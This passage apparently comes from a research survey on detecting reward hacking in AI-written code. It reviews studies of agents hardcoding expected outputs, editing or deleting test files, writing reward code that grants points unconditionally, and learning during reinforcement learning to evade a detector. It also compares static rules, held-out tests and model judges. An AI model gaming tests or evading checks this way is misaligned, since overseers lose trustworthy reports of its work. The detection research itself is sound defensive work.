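- *CodeChecker* requires the program to define and launch a kernel, and forbids its main function from calling PyTorch's computing functions.
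- Tam and colleagues reject programs without a CUDA kernel (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors), programs that leave all the work to existing libraries, and programs that modify their inputs.

Tam and colleagues also guard against fake programs that reserve memory for an answer and return it without writing to every position. If the reference program has just finished, that memory may still contain the correct answer, which lets the fake pass the numerical test. They prevent this by keeping the reference's memory occupied until the comparison is over. A dataflow analysis could find the problem without running the program, because no path leads from the input to the unwritten positions.

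A static rule can also target constants in reward code. *CUA-Gym* (2026) builds training tasks for agents that operate a computer, and has a model write the code that scores the agent's work. In early versions, the model sometimes wrote code that set `chart_verified = True` and then awarded half a point if `chart_verified` was true, so an agent would earn the half point whatever its chart looked like. The current system scans for such patterns, rejects code that matches one and tells the model which pattern it matched. Constant propagation would also find this example, along with versions that a fixed pattern might miss, such as `chart_verified = 1 < 2`.

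### A drop in cheating after three changes at once

A much larger test took place on KernelBot, a platform where people and coding agents compete to write fast kernels. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added a three-layer defence: static rules written by experts, checks for speeds the hardware could not physically reach, and a language-model judge that can use tools. When the judge flags a new kind of cheating with high confidence, the system turns its finding into a rule.

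The data cover 182,798 submissions to three competitions over 32 days:

| | Submissions | Hacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KernelGuard | 141,800 | 4,889 | 3.45% |
| After KernelGuard | 40,998 | 152 | 0.37% |

At the earlier rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked, so the actual number was 89% lower than expected. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the static rules contributed, because they were introduced together with the other layers. Even counting the submissions each rule caught would credit the rules for patterns the judge had discovered.

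A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes. The competitors may have changed, or the later stages of a competition may have offered fewer chances to cheat. Some people may have stopped cheating after a rejection, while others may have switched to methods that KernelGuard can't detect. If the system's own findings determined which submissions counted as hacked, undetected hacks would make the later rate look better than it was.

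To measure each layer separately, researchers could run each one alone on the same stored submissions. People would then need to label a random sample, including submissions that every layer had passed.

### Counting literals from the tests

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured static features separately. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve programming-contest problems in up to three rounds. The model could edit the tests in some attempts and only read them in others. GPT-5.4 checked most of the attempts for hardcoded outputs, special-casing, test tampering and other ways around the evaluation. A human reviewer agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample of 305.

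The researchers trained simple statistical classifiers on two groups of features. Fifteen features compared the test file before and after the attempt, and seven came from the solution file. The seven included the share of the visible test inputs and expected outputs that appear as literals, the number of statements that print a literal, and whether the program reads its input at all, which is a crude unused-parameter rule.

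The scores below are the probability that a classifier ranks a cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Static features | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 from the test file | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 from the solution file | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| all 22 | 0.991 | 0.973 |

When the tests were editable, 98.2% of the cheating attempts changed them, so the solution file often contained little evidence. When the tests were read-only, the model had to cheat in the solution file, and seven simple features were enough to find most of the cheating. This is good evidence that lint-like checks can detect hardcoded answers if the checker can compare them with the tests.

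However, these fakes were unusually open. The prompt for the read-only attempts told the model it could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs, so there was little reason to disguise a stored answer. When the researchers removed this permission, only about 1% of attempts cheated.

False alarms also matter more when cheating is rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts, the classifier with all 22 features found 87.8% of the cheating among read-only attempts that passed the visible tests. If the same rates held for 10,000 programs of which 100 were hardcoded, it would flag about 88 hardcoded programs and 99 honest ones. A reviewer would still have to read about 187 flagged programs, instead of all 10,000.

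Jiang and colleagues also used several detectors as penalties during reinforcement learning, so the model could raise its reward by evading them. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests cheated. A detector based on word frequencies failed. By step 240, it gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, most of which no longer contained comments. With the seven solution-file features as the penalty, 10.5% of passing solutions still cheated after 120 steps. With all 22 features, the share was 1.2%, and the model did not learn to evade the detector within 240 steps.

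Running constant propagation before counting literals would expose an 87 written as `90 - 3`, but it would miss answers stored in an encoding the tool couldn't decode.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for checking coding benchmarks, leaves the final decision to a human reviewer. It extracts the literals from a code change and searches the tests for them. The reviewer then examines each match. A shared 0 or standard error message is usually harmless, while an exact expected output is suspicious. If the code seems to single out a test input, the reviewer changes that input slightly and runs the program again.

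A match can be misleading even when the value is distinctive. Gabor and colleagues reproduce a program that compares its result with several expected answers, such as 33.4 and 929.0, and prints the matching text. The program calculates the correct answer before making these comparisons, so it isn't the lookup table it resembles. The branches only format the answer, because the tests demanded a different number of decimal places for each output. Gabor and colleagues don't count it as cheating, although GPT-5 flagged it. A backward slice would help here because it would include the calculation that produced the number.

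### Held-out tests, file edits and judges

The program comes from EvilGenie, in which Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit the test files, so cheating was easy. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, either because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or because a test contradicted the problem statement.

The rates of hardcoding for three commercial coding agents were:

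| Agent and model | 145 ordinary problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

These percentages represent very few programs. The 2.1% is three solutions, and the 44.4% is four. All three models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models hardcode answers. The difference between the two columns is still informative, because an agent may be unable to pass an ambiguous problem's tests without hardcoding answers or changing the tests.

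Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting cheating, none of which used dataflow analysis. One was to hold out up to 30% of each problem's test cases, with a maximum of 10. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Of these, seven were cheating, three used heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

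Held-out tests also missed problems. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test. At least two of its three hardcoded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a reviewer who examined only programs that passed those tests would not have seen them. A static check can cover such programs because it works whether or not they pass.

Checking for edits to the test files produced a different kind of false alarm. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The solution was correct in every such case.

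Language-model judges did better. They received the problem and the final solution, and classified it as legitimate, heuristic or cheating. On 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 known cases and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved an ambiguous problem with an incorrect test that the judge couldn't see. People reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the true number of misses could be higher.

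Judges performed much worse on *TRACE*, a benchmark of 517 synthetic conversations between users and coding agents, 249 of them free of cheating. Claude Code wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*). The benchmark covers 54 kinds of cheating, including hardcoded values. The researchers chose what to include, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents hardcode answers in practice.

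GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score for detection, at 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 combines the share of hacks a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and here it is averaged with the equivalent score for honest conversations. When judging conversations individually, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest one, but it missed many hacks.

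EvilGenie's judges had an easier task than TRACE's because they read short programs for well-defined problems. TRACE's judges read conversations that averaged about 26 messages and were generated by prompting for subtle cheating. They often accepted conduct that the user in the conversation had accepted or the agent had openly admitted.

They also tended to treat degenerate implementations, a category that includes hardcoded values, as poor engineering rather than cheating. Deshpande and colleagues tried a more explicit prompt, but the tendency remained. A judge could make the same mistake here:

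```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    # Conservative default until we tune the risk model.
    return 87
```

The comment might be true, and a judge could reasonably call the function unfinished, but the bank still has no fraud score. A rule for constant returns reports the function whatever the comment says, and leaves the question of intent to the reviewer. Judges have an advantage when the rule wasn't written to catch the problem. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, an untrained Qwen3-8B that answered whether a solution took a shortcut scored 0.995 on the read-only attempts, slightly above the static classifiers.

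### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No 2026 study appears to use slicing, taint analysis or another dependence analysis to find functions in AI-written code whose outputs ignore their inputs. The existing studies either use simpler rules or apply dependence analysis to a different problem.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that language models generated from the same descriptions. They checked the Python functions with Pylint. The models' code was about half as long as the human code, and unused parameters were among its typical repetitive problems. These unused parameters don't mean that the functions were fakes, because a model working from a description may not have the surrounding code that explains what a parameter is for.

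*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses slicing on programs that call language models, not on programs that models wrote. These programs usually insert data into a prompt at marked positions. The study identifies positions whose contents don't affect the reply and leaves the code that prepares them out of the slice. This made slices 23% smaller on average where there was such code to remove. Similarly, if a `fraud_score` function sent its transactions to a language model, an ordinary slice would include the transactions even if the model always replied "87".

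The missing experiment could use Jiang and colleagues' data, since they are releasing the programs with labels for hardcoding. A researcher could treat each program's input as the source and its printed output as the sink, then compare the programs that have no data path between the two with the labelled fakes. An analysis of explicit flows should flag constant outputs and many of the lookups, along with some honest programs that print only "yes" or "no". The researcher could then use the labels to count how many honest programs a reviewer would have to read for each fake.
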